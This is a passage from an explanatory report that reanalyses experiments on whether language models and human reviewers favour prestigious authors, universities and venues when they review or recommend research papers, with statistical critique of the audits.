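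The drop is uncertain because the blind rate is based on 41 rejections in 500 responses. A simple test comparing blind and named papers gives a p-value of 0.218, so if names had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The regression gives a far smaller p-value, but it calculates its margin of error by grouping responses by author name. The blind responses have no name, so they probably form a single group, which can make the effect look much more certain than it is.

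The gap between the universities is much better established because it rests on 80,000 responses per question. Less prestigious universities lowered the editor's score by about 1.0%, or 0.8 points out of 100, and the reviewer's score by 0.6%. They raised the rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.045. Papers with authors from either kind of university did better than the blind papers. If the blind figures can be trusted, the averages suggest that a famous university helps more than an obscure one hurts.

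Nearly all the rejections seem to come from the three papers in biology and medicine. The editor never desk-rejected a paper from the other two fields. Its overall desk-rejection rate stayed at almost exactly 10% under every name and university, which is what would happen if it rejected the same one of the ten papers every time. Naming a less prestigious university raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.6 points on the biology and medicine papers and by almost nothing on the others. Averaged over all ten papers, that increase comes to the reported 0.5 points.

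PNAS had already published all ten papers, so most were probably far from the threshold for rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger prestige effect on unpublished work, where more papers are borderline. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Correcting for many tests

Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests when they divided their results by field. With the usual threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.05, each test of a cue with no effect has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If no cue had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

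1 − 0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.96.

Like Leysen and colleagues, they corrected for this with Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, 65, the next by 64, and so on. Results count as significant until a product exceeds 0.05. That result and all later ones fail. The multiplier falls by one each time because every result that passes leaves one fewer test that could still produce a false alarm.

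For example, less prestigious universities lowered the reviewer's score by 1.1% on the biological papers, with a p-value of 0.00098. That would be strong evidence if it were the only test. But six of the 65 tests have smaller p-values, so this p-value is multiplied by 59, which gives about 0.058 and narrowly misses significance.

Six results remained significant after correction. Three were the editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. The other three were the reviewer's 0.5% penalty in the physical sciences and two small penalties in the social sciences, one for women and one for Black authors. No effect on rejections in any single field remained significant, and the 1.6-point increase in biology had a p-value of 0.062 even before correction.

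Howell and colleagues also corrected two other groups of tests of whether the effects of gender and race depend on the university. Women's rejection rate was 0.6 points higher than men's at less prestigious universities and 1.0 point lower at prestigious ones. Neither gap was significant after correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them was. Such a difference can be significant when neither gap is, because gaps in opposite directions add together. A higher rejection rate for Black authors at prestigious universities was not significant after correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.914.

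They did not apply the correction to the overall effect of prestige on rejections, which had a p-value of 0.045. Their main results contain five tests of prestige, one for each question put to the model, and this p-value is the third smallest. Holm's method would therefore multiply it by three, giving 0.135.

In the abstract of the paper's September 2025 version, Howell and colleagues reported a "strong and consistent" prestige bias in which papers from less prestigious universities faced a significantly higher risk of rejection. In the August 2026 revision, they describe the lower quality scores as the reliable finding and most of the effects on rejection as fragile. The revision is the better guide, although even the effect on scores comes from only ten papers. Holm's method limits false positives when many tests are run on the same papers, but it can't show whether ten other papers would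 give the same result.

### Generated CVs

Howell and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind the lower scores by having GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write CVs for their fictional authors. It wrote five for each of 1,600 combinations of name, university and field. If the model associates academics at obscure universities with lower achievement, the CVs should show this.

The invented academics at prestigious universities had published 39 papers on average, compared with 15 for those at less prestigious ones. Their papers were also in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). These academics were far more likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at American institutions that do less research. The model also gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, whereas the national figures are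 53.7% and 40.8%.

These CVs show what GPT-4.1 nano writes when asked for a typical career, but they may not explain GPT-4o-mini's reviews. The two are different models. Each request for a CV also stated the author's gender and race and whether the university was prestigious, so the model didn't have to infer these from the names. Labeling a university as low in prestige also encourages the model to write a modest career.

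The results for women are another reason to doubt that assumptions like those in the CVs drove the reviews. The CVs gave women fewer publications, fewer citations and less tenure than men, yet gender had very little effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Some of the invented differences also depend on how the researchers asked. When the model stated an average impact factor directly, it gave women a lower figure than men, but when it listed their publications one by one, the averages were almost identical.

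### Transplant papers and a null result

Shen and colleagues collected 200 papers on organ transplants, 50 from each quarter of the journal rankings, and asked five open-source models to predict which quarter each paper came from. They showed every model each paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. They chose the institutions from a ranking by citations, where the National Institutes of Health came first and the Walter Reed Army Institute last.

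None of the models showed a statistically significant link between affiliation and the quarter of the rankings they chose for a paper. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top half. The p-values come from the researchers' own test, which uses all four quarters.

| Model | No affiliation | Prestigious | Less prestigious | p-value |
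|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 187 | 185 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 167 | 163 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 27 | 24 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 76 | 84 | 82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 71 | 61 | 0.054 |

The results for Gemma and Qwen don't fit a preference for prestige, although both came close to significance and the abstract calls them "substantially biased". Gemma placed 19 blind papers in the bottom quarter, compared with 7 and 8 when an affiliation was shown, and its low p-value comes mainly from those blind papers. Qwen placed six blind papers in the top quarter, compared with two with the prestigious affiliation and one with the other.

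Even so, the null result doesn't rule out a small effect. All five models placed slightly more papers in the top half under the prestigious affiliation than under the less prestigious one, by 2 to 10 papers out of 200. If affiliation made no difference, all five would differ in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The researchers could also have used a more sensitive test. Theirs treats the three versions of each paper as unrelated papers instead of comparing them with each other. It also ignores the order of the quarters, so a move from third to second counts the same as a move from second to third.

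The less prestigious affiliation may also have been a weak cue. Walter Reed is a long-established medical research institute, and models may not associate it with low standing, whatever its rank. The models were also poor at the task. None guessed the right quarter for more than 35% of the papers, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they placed most papers in the same one or two quarters whatever the affiliation. Since they responded so little to the papers, they may also have responded little to other cues such as affiliation.

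On the other hand, if researchers at leading institutions publish more often in leading journals, affiliation is legitimate evidence for guessing a paper's journal. The small differences therefore suggest that these models made little use of a cue that might have helped them.

Two smaller experiments on medical abstracts found different results with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by von Wedel and colleagues, who combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and found a difference of only 1.7% in acceptance between higher and lower tiers. *Bias in Large Language Models (LLMs) for Kidney Transplant Publications*, by Kligys, Kuppachi and colleagues, compared acceptance of 40 abstracts before and after revealing affiliations. GPT-3.5's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 95% for papers from prestigious institutions (five more papers) and fell from 81% to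 76% for the rest (one fewer). Llama 3 and Mistral showed no significant difference, but they had accepted at least 97.5% of the papers with no affiliation shown, which left little room for an increase.

### Whether identical content makes prestige uninformative

Howell and colleagues argue that the lower scores in their audit can't come from a sensible use of evidence. Every version of a paper has the same content, so they say the university adds no information about the work, and a model that responds to it is responding only to status.

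This argument would work if the model could judge a paper's quality from its text without error. In the noisy-reading example from the first section, the most accurate judge possible scored two identical papers half a point apart. It used the university because the text left the paper's quality uncertain, and keeping the content identical doesn't remove that uncertainty. Howell and colleagues assigned the universities at random, but the model receives one version at a time, with nothing to indicate the random assignment. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model made an error.

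They do consider one defence of the model, in which an editor with limited space rejects a weak-looking paper from a strong laboratory in the hope of getting a better one later. They reply that their model judged each paper separately, with no queue and no limit on acceptances. The noisy-reading defence doesn't depend on a queue or a limit, since it applies even to a judge who sees only one paper.

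The blind scores provide a better test. A judge that weighs evidence sensibly and sees no university should assume an average author, so its blind score should lie between its scores for prestigious and less prestigious universities. In the PNAS audit, GPT-4o-mini scored blind papers below both groups. It did the same in the economics audit, and scored them below even papers with the names of random people. No model placed more of the transplant papers in the top half without an affiliation than with either kind of affiliation.

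Chance could explain any one of these results, but together they suggest that some models rate a paper higher just because it names an author. A reviewer that weighed prestige sensibly wouldn't be expected to do this, unless it took a missing name as a sign of an unfinished draft. Gemma rated the blind economics papers below those from the three elite institutions and above those from the other three, which fits the noisy-reading account better.

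The account also predicts that prestige matters less where work is easier to check. The editor's penalty for less prestigious universities was smallest in the physical sciences, where Howell and colleagues included applied mathematics and statistics, and largest in the social sciences. That is consistent with the prediction if mathematical work is the easiest to check. Howell and colleagues suggest that prestige matters most in biology, which depends on expensive laboratories, and less in the social sciences, where readers can check claims against public data. The editor's penalty was in fact larger in the social sciences than in biology, but three or four papers per field are too few to decide between the explanations.

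### Blinding and author recognition

A journal that wants to treat authors equally can hide their names without settling this question. Both Howell and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend removing all identifying information before a model sees a manuscript. Howell and colleagues point out that blinding is easier to enforce for a model than for a person. A human reviewer may have heard the author present the work, whereas software can delete the names from every submission and record exactly what the model received. They also expect blinding to work better than telling the model to be fair, because such instructions had superficial or unstable effects in experiments on other high-stakes decisions.

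A model may still be able to name a paper's authors after their names are deleted. GPT-4o-mini did this for six of the ten PNAS papers, without internet access. Howell and colleagues could disguise those papers by rewriting their titles and abstracts, but a conference can't routinely do that to its submissions.

Author recognition may also have affected the economics audit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose recently published papers so that the models couldn't identify who had written them, but economists usually circulate their work as preprints long before publication. If a model recognised some of the authors, its blind ratings were not fully blind, and part of its apparent ability to tell better journals from worse ones by the text alone could have come from recognising those authors.

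Software could identify authors before chatbots became common. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on more than two million research papers. Using only a manuscript's text and the author names in its bibliography, the network correctly attributed up to 73% of papers in groups with as many as 2,000 possible authors. This required a purpose-built system, which few reviewers would go to the trouble of using.

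*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models can identify a paper's author from its title and abstract alone. For each of more than 12,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, a model ranked five candidate authors, including the real one, by how likely each was to have written it. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, put the real author first in 42% of cases. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so in 11%.

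The comparison with people makes the model look better than it is. The researchers did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that something about the choice of candidates misled them. The model's 42% is about twice the chance rate, and choosing from a list of candidates is much easier than naming an author without one. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and preprints often appear months before publication.

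The result also depends heavily on who the other candidates are. Gloire and Mitra counted how many candidates it took for the model's combined probability to reach 50%, and how often this shortlist contained the real author. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist averaged 1.8 names and contained the real author 84% of the time, compared with 36% for a random shortlist of the same length. When the other four came from Semantic Scholar, a search service that recommends related papers, the shortlist averaged about two names and contained the real author 62% of the time, compared with 39% for a random one.

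The hardest set of candidates came from OpenAlex, a research catalogue, and had more closely matching interests. For this set, the model's shortlist averaged 2.8 names and included the real author about 51% of the time, slightly below the 56% expected from random picks. Gloire and Mitra conclude that traces of authorship persist even among closely matched candidates, but on this measure the model did no better than chance. It seems to have relied mostly on the topic, which can identify an author in a small specialty but is much less informative in a crowded one.

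An author doesn't appear to need fame to be identified. When Gloire and Mitra treated the most published author of each paper as the one to find, the shortlist contained that person about 54% of the time, compared with 52% for the least published author. Random shortlists of about two names would contain the right person 40% of the time.

These experiments asked the models to identify authors, but none measured whether a model asked only for a review recognises the author anyway and changes its rating. Researchers could test this by collecting blind ratings, then asking the model to name the authors, and then checking whether the papers it attributes to famous people get lower ratings when their titles and abstracts are disguised.

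Web search makes it much easier for a model to identify a submission's authors, because searching for the title often turns up a preprint with their names on it. A conference that runs its own model can switch search off, but it can't do so when a reviewer pastes the manuscript into a personal chatbot.

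## How human reviewers respond to the same cues

A journal considering a model reviewer needs to know how it compares with human reviewers. Howell and colleagues write that the right benchmark for their own audit is how human reviewers already respond to status. Three experiments, in finance, orthopaedics and computer science, measure that response.

### One finance paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real manuscript by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Each researcher saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Both men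 worked at Chapman, so the university stayed constant, and the paper had not appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

The name can also affect who agrees to review. When the invitation email named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied accepted, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues therefore used reviewers whose invitation named nobody and who saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. These are their recommendations:

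| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Compared with the blind baseline, Smith's famous name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's obscure name raised it by about 17. Reviewers would produce this order if they assumed that an unnamed author was average. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, rated blind PNAS papers below papers from either kind of university.

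The names also changed how reviewers judged the paper's contents. About a fifth agreed that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Inoua's name, just over a third when they saw no name, and nearly three fifths when they saw Smith's. The gap between the two names was about as wide on this question as on whether the subject was worth investigating. If reviewers were using the name only to fill in what they couldn't check, the gap should have been narrower for the conclusions, because they had the evidence in front of them. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression of someone raises ratings of their other qualities.

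All these reports concern one paper, so they give little evidence of how the effect varies between papers. Reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was testing. Some may also have taken "Sabiou Inoua" for a foreign name and reacted to that, and the design can't separate that reaction from one to his obscurity.

The 65.4% probably overstates what an unknown author faces at a journal that names authors in its invitations. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua judged the paper more leniently than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. Compared with anonymous review, Inoua's disadvantage among these reviewers was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage was significant.

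### A surgery paper with planted errors

In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and put five subtle errors in it (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016). An orthopaedics journal sent it to 256 reviewers, of whom 119 completed a review. Of these, 62 saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons listed as authors, and the other 57 saw no names.

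In an experiment reported in Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of reviewers who saw the famous authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods higher, although both groups read the same methods section. The experiment had no version with little-known authors, so it measures only how much a famous name helps.

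The planted errors tested whether reviewers read papers by famous authors less carefully. Okike and colleagues had predicted that they would, according to a copy of the trial's registration in MedPath's *testing authorship bias peer review*. The two groups found similar numbers of errors, so missed errors can't explain the extra acceptances. But both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, as the American Council on Science and Health noted in *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*. Less careful reading could therefore have lowered the count only slightly.

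The two models in Alharbi's audit also missed most of the planted errors. Because there was so little scrutiny to begin with, neither experiment is a good test of whether a famous name reduces it.

### Famous authors, universities and companies at a conference

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on 500 papers at WSDM, an annual conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the papers received two reviews from each group.

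The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores and rankings to estimate each paper's quality. They then tested whether reviewers who saw the authors favoured certain papers more than that quality would predict. Their model, leaving out the terms that were not significant, is

log odds of a positive score = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + 0.74 × top company.

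The odds are the probability of a positive score divided by the probability of any other score. Quality is measured in standard deviations, and each of the other terms is 1 if the description fits the paper and 0 if not. Each characteristic multiplies the odds by *e* raised to the power of its coefficient.

| Characteristic | Definition | Papers | Odds multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
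| Famous author | At least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications | 81 | 1.63 (1.05–2.53) |
| Top university | One of the top 50 for computer science | 135 | 1.58 (1.09–2.29) |
| Top company | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 (1.31–3.35) |

For a paper of average quality with none of these characteristics, the model predicts a 14% chance of a positive score from a reviewer who can see who wrote it. That chance rises to 20% with an author from a top university, 21% with a famous author and 25% with an author from a top company. Having a woman among the authors multiplies the odds by 0.78, but this effect was not statistically significant.

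*The role of author identities in peer review* points to published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and colleagues themselves raise one difficulty, which is that reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Reviewers who could see authors' identities bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some of the enthusiasm in their reviews may come from how papers were matched to reviewers.

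Two blind reviews are also a noisy measure of quality. The scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. By a standard formula, the average of two such scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.55, so about 55% of its variation reflects something the reviewers agree on. If papers from top universities really are better, adjusting for the blind scores removes only about 55% of the difference. The other 45% would look like an effect of the university even if every reviewer ignored the university.

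A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Noise alone would produce the whole university effect if blind reviewers scored papers from top universities higher by about

(0.46 / 0.80) × (0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.7 standard deviations.

That would be a large gap, so noise probably explains only part of the effect. The experiment may also understate the effect, because the PDFs carried no names and reviewers in the group that could see the authors had to notice them on the conference website.

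Other experiments on people found less prestige bias. Rebecca Blank's study at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review between 1987 and 1989. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under both systems, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* found only weak evidence that reviewers were influenced by authors' countries and institutions. Prestige bias in human reviewers varies, so there is no single human level to compare a model with.

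### Comparing the sizes

Odds also allow a comparison between people and models. In the finance experiment, the odds of a recommendation to reject were higher under Inoua's name than under Smith's by a factor of

(0.654 / 0.346) ÷ (0.226 / 0.774) ≈ 6.5.

In the PNAS audit, Howell and colleagues describe the effect of a less prestigious university as a rise in the rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. The factor is

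(0.072 / 0.928) ÷ (0.067 / 0.933) ≈ 1.08.

The 6.7% is the overall rejection rate, not the rate for prestigious universities, but the raw group averages, 6.9% and 6.4%, also give a ratio of 1.08. The table below compares these results with the other human experiments. Each ratio measures how much a higher-status author or institution improves the odds of a favourable recommendation. The intervals for the finance, surgery and PNAS results are approximate, calculated from published counts or p-values.

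| Reviewers | Cue | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People, finance paper | Nobel laureate instead of little-known co-author | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| People, surgery paper | Two past presidents instead of no names | 3.1 (1.2–7.9) |
| People, WSDM | Top university, after adjusting for blind scores | 1.58 (1.09–2.29) |
| People, *American Economic Review* | Top-50 institution | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini, PNAS papers | Prestigious instead of less prestigious university | 1.08 (1.00–1.17) |

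The human ratio of 6.5 came from a Nobel laureate's name and the model's 1.08 came from a university, so the gap between them doesn't show that models are fairer than people. A laureate is a much stronger cue because Smith's name brings to mind one man's career, while thousands of people work at Stanford, some of them on weak papers. When human reviewers responded to universities, the ratios were 1.58 and 1.02, and the model's 1.08 lies between them.

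The economics audit by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, which compared eminent economists with random names, is a closer match for the finance experiment. If the finance reviewers' recommendations are scored from 1 for reject to 4 for accept, they average 2.57 under Smith's name and 1.47 under Inoua's, a gap of 37% of the scale's range. In the economics audit, the gap between eminent men and random male names was 0.08 to 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 2% to 8% of the range. So people may well respond more strongly to a famous name than those four models do. But the models rated nearly everything highly, which left less room for a famous name to raise their ratings.

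The papers also differ. GPT-4o-mini recommended rejecting only 8.2% of the blind PNAS papers, while the finance reviewers recommended rejecting their blind paper 48.2% of the time. Odds ratios account for some of this difference, since a ratio of 1.08 means half a percentage point when rejections are rare and about two points when rejections and acceptances are equally common. But they don't account for how rejections are spread across papers. If all the model's rejections fell on one of the ten papers, its rejection rate for that paper would be about 64% with a prestigious university and 69% with a less prestigious one, an odds ratio of 1.25. Pooling that paper with the nine the model never rejects would lower the ratio to 1.08.

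Prior publication may explain only part of GPT-4o-mini's low rejection rate for the PNAS papers. In an older experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and obscure institutions. Nine received a full review, and eight of those were rejected. The experiment had no comparison group under the original names, so the rejections may reflect unreliable reviewing as much as prestige. Even so, human reviewers did reject papers that had already been published, so GPT-4o-mini may simply be lenient.

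The effect of university on models looks larger at a tougher acceptance threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted how many of 252 conference papers crossed an acceptance threshold when attributed to strong and to weak universities. If each of their four models accepted 80 papers with no author shown, which matches the conference's acceptance rate, their counts imply that the odds of acceptance were 1.2 to 1.4 times as high for a strong university as for a weak one. All four estimates fall within the interval for human reviewers at WSDM. On this evidence, models may respond to universities about as much as people do.

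Human experiments can't detect effects as small as the ones that model audits report. If about half of reviewers recommend rejection, an experiment would need more than 10,000 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.08. Huber and colleagues sent about 3,300 invitations and obtained about 100 reports per group. Experiments on people would usually miss a small bias that an audit could easily find in a model by running the model thousands of times.

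The comparison will remain uncertain until people and models review the same manuscripts with the same names attached. Howell and colleagues call this the natural next step. No one seems to have published such an experiment on author identity, although researchers have compared how human and model judges respond to fake references in graded answers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared human reviews of conference papers with reviews written entirely by models and found that the models gave substantially higher ratings, but it didn't vary author identity. A full test would use unpublished papers, some of them near the acceptance threshold, and include a blind version of each. It would also assign reviewers at random, because people, unlike models, can decline to review a paper by an unknown author.

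### When people read a model's review

Most venues leave the decision to people, so a biased model review matters to the extent that it changes their decisions. This could happen even under double-blind review, because a chatbot that has found the authors online can give the reviewer an assessment biased by a name the reviewer never saw.

A direct test would show human reviewers a model review written under either a famous or an obscure name and measure how much their own scores change, but nobody appears to have run one. *Comparison of DeepSeek AI and Human Reviewers in Structured Evaluation*, a pilot study of neurosurgery manuscripts, reports that it is unclear whether a model's recommendations affect reviewers' judgements at all.

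Indirect evidence suggests that AI help might make human reviewers more lenient. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a study by Russo Latona and colleagues, who estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 involved AI help. These reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same paper. Papers that received one had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers that didn't, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. But the researchers inferred the use of AI instead of observing it, and lenient reviewers may be more inclined to use a chatbot.

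Randomised trials avoid that problem, but the existing ones don't isolate the effect of reading a biased verdict. Howell and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after receiving feedback from a model. This shows that some reviewers will act on a model's suggestions, but the suggestions were about reviews they had already written and didn't offer a competing verdict on the paper. At ICML 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* compared reviewers randomly assigned to a ban on models or to a permissive policy, including on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. This comparison measures the effect of being allowed to use a model, but the permissive policy didn't let models assess papers, and some reviewers under the ban used one anyway.

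*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that reviewers who see the same AI assessment can repeat each other's mistakes, and that giving it to only one of them may work better. Suppose a model rates a paper 0.4 points too high because of the author's university, and each reviewer who reads the model's review raises their own score by a quarter of that error, or 0.1 points. If all four reviewers read it, their average score also rises by 0.1 points, and adding more reviewers who read it won't reduce the error. If only one of the four reads it, the average rises by 0.025 points.

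AAAI shows reviewers the AI review only after they submit their own, so at least their first scores are independent of it. Reviewers may also be slow to revise a score they have already given. After the WSDM experiment ended, the blind reviewers learned who the authors were and changed 41 of their nearly one thousand scores. Reviewers who had known all along changed 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. An AI review might influence reviewers more than a name revealed late, because it also gives them reasons to change their minds.

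## Paper recommendations after venues and citation records are swapped

Unlike reviewing, recommending papers puts them in direct competition, so a cue that makes one look slightly better can decide which one gets read. AI search tools typically rank papers using the title, abstract and publication details, including the venue and citation count.

An audit presented in 2026 at EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference, changed papers' venues and citation records but left their titles and abstracts alone. The researchers wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics and gave eight models ten candidate papers for each question. Each model had to recommend one paper and justify its choice in two or three sentences.

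Each paper came with its venue (the journal or conference that published it), its citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. The h-index summarises how widely researchers cite an author's work. An author with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each, but not eight with at least eight.

### One set of ten papers

Each set contained three papers from the top citation tier, three from the middle, two from the bottom and two recent ones. One question was how to improve sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text, for product reviews that contain conflicting opinions. One candidate paper, from the leading computational linguistics conference NAACL, had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. Another, from a little-known engineering venue, had 60 citations and no author with an h-index above 7.

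In the swapped version, these two papers exchanged venues, citation counts and h-indices. The researchers combined all the cues into an authority score between 0 and 1. The swap lowered the NAACL paper's score from 0.912 to 0.157 and raised the other paper's by the same amount.

In the inflated version, a third paper's citations rose from 22 to 110 and its highest h-index from 4 to 77, while its venue stayed the same. This raised its authority score from 0.373 to 0.737, still below the NAACL paper's. Even a model that always chose the most authoritative candidate would not switch to this paper, so inflation is a weaker test than swapping.

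### How many choices changed

The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations after the swap and 21.7% after inflation. The 39.2% is an average over three prompts, two of which included an instruction to ignore prestige. With the ordinary prompt, the models changed 44.2% of their recommendations after the swap.

The table shows averages over all three prompts. The third column of figures is the swap rate minus the inflation rate.

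| Model | Changed after swap (%) | Changed after inflation (%) | Difference (points) | Inflated papers chosen, relative to chance | Reasons that mention authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.92 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 0.97 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.97 | 11.0 |
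| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 1.14 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 1.01 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6 | 28.8 | 22.8 | 1.43 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 35.2 | 28.0 | 1.10 | 34.6 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because the researchers used the models' default settings and ran each prompt only once. They did not measure how often a model changes its recommendation when nothing about the papers has changed. Their significance test compares the flip rates with zero, so a model that chose partly at random would pass even if it ignored the records.

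The difference between the two rates gives a rough minimum for the effect of swapping, because about as many choices should change by chance in both versions. The difference is 17.5 points across all eight models. It is only 6.5 points for DeepSeek, so much of that model's high flip rate may come from inconsistent choices.

Inconsistency could also explain part of the gap between large and small models. The researchers suggest that the later training of the three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, reduces authority bias. To check this, they ran GPT-4o-mini, whose flip rate after a swap was 37.6%, 15.2 points above GPT-5.4's. But GPT-4o-mini also changed 22.7% of its choices after inflation. Subtracting each model's rate after inflation from its rate after a swap leaves 14.9 points for GPT-4o-mini, only 4.9 more than for GPT-5.4.

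In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) shows how an audit can control for chance. He asked three models 60 questions that each have two defensible answers, running every question five times with no cue. He kept a question for a given model only if at least four of the five answers agreed. In a control that showed the competing answer under a neutral heading, the models chose that answer 5.4% of the time. The recommendation audit has no comparable figure.

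### Whether the choices followed the records

The clearest evidence that models follow authority is the share of recommendations that went to each tier, because a flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. Top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of recommendations when shown with their own records. After the swap, they received 32.5%. Random variation is unlikely to move an average over thousands of choices by nearly 20 points.

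The results seem different for the inflated papers. The models chose them 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude chose them less often than expected, at 0.92 times the chance rate.

The researchers' description of how many papers they inflated conflicts with their figures. They describe inflating one paper in each set of ten, which a random choice would pick 10% of the time, but their chance rate of 25.6% implies two or three inflated papers per set. They also place the inflated papers in the middle tier, but that whole tier received only 22.8% of recommendations after inflation, less than the 27.1% that went to inflated papers, so some inflated papers must have come from other tiers.

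Chance is also the wrong comparison, because papers outside the top tier did worse than chance even with their own records. The middle tier filled 30% of the places but received 20.8% of recommendations, or 0.69 times the chance rate. The figure was 0.59 for the bottom tier and 0.77 for recent papers. If the inflated papers were typical of these tiers, a rise to 1.06 would mean that inflation made models choose them roughly 40% to 80% more often. For the same reason, a figure of 0.92 doesn't show that GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted inflation. The researchers could settle this by comparing how often each model chose the same papers before and after inflation.

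After inflation, 68.2% of the changed choices in the audit moved to a paper with a higher authority score, but after the swap only 40.9% did. A model that favours better records should move to higher-scoring papers in both cases. The lower figure would make sense if the audit compared the new choice with the record that the old choice had before the swap, because a move away from a top-tier paper would then usually count as a move down. But chance would then no longer give 50%, and the 68.2% would also be hard to interpret.

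*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that search the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers first identified the websites that each model favoured or avoided. They then paired items that met the same requirements, one from each kind of site, and swapped the site labels. Every item appeared under both labels and in both positions, so neither its content nor its place in the list could explain a difference in how often models chose it. In the paper searches, models chose an item 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it carried the favoured label. The effect was significant for all 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

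These gaps are between sites chosen because the model already preferred one to the other, so the average gap between two random sites would be smaller. The label is also the name of a website, such as ScienceDirect, which is a weaker sign of a paper's standing than a conference name.

Song and colleagues also looked at searches where one item met one more requirement than another and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the median rate of choosing the worse item was 68%. The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral. These figures cover all three kinds of search and come from items as the models found them, so other differences between the items may contribute.

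### Venue, h-index and affiliation

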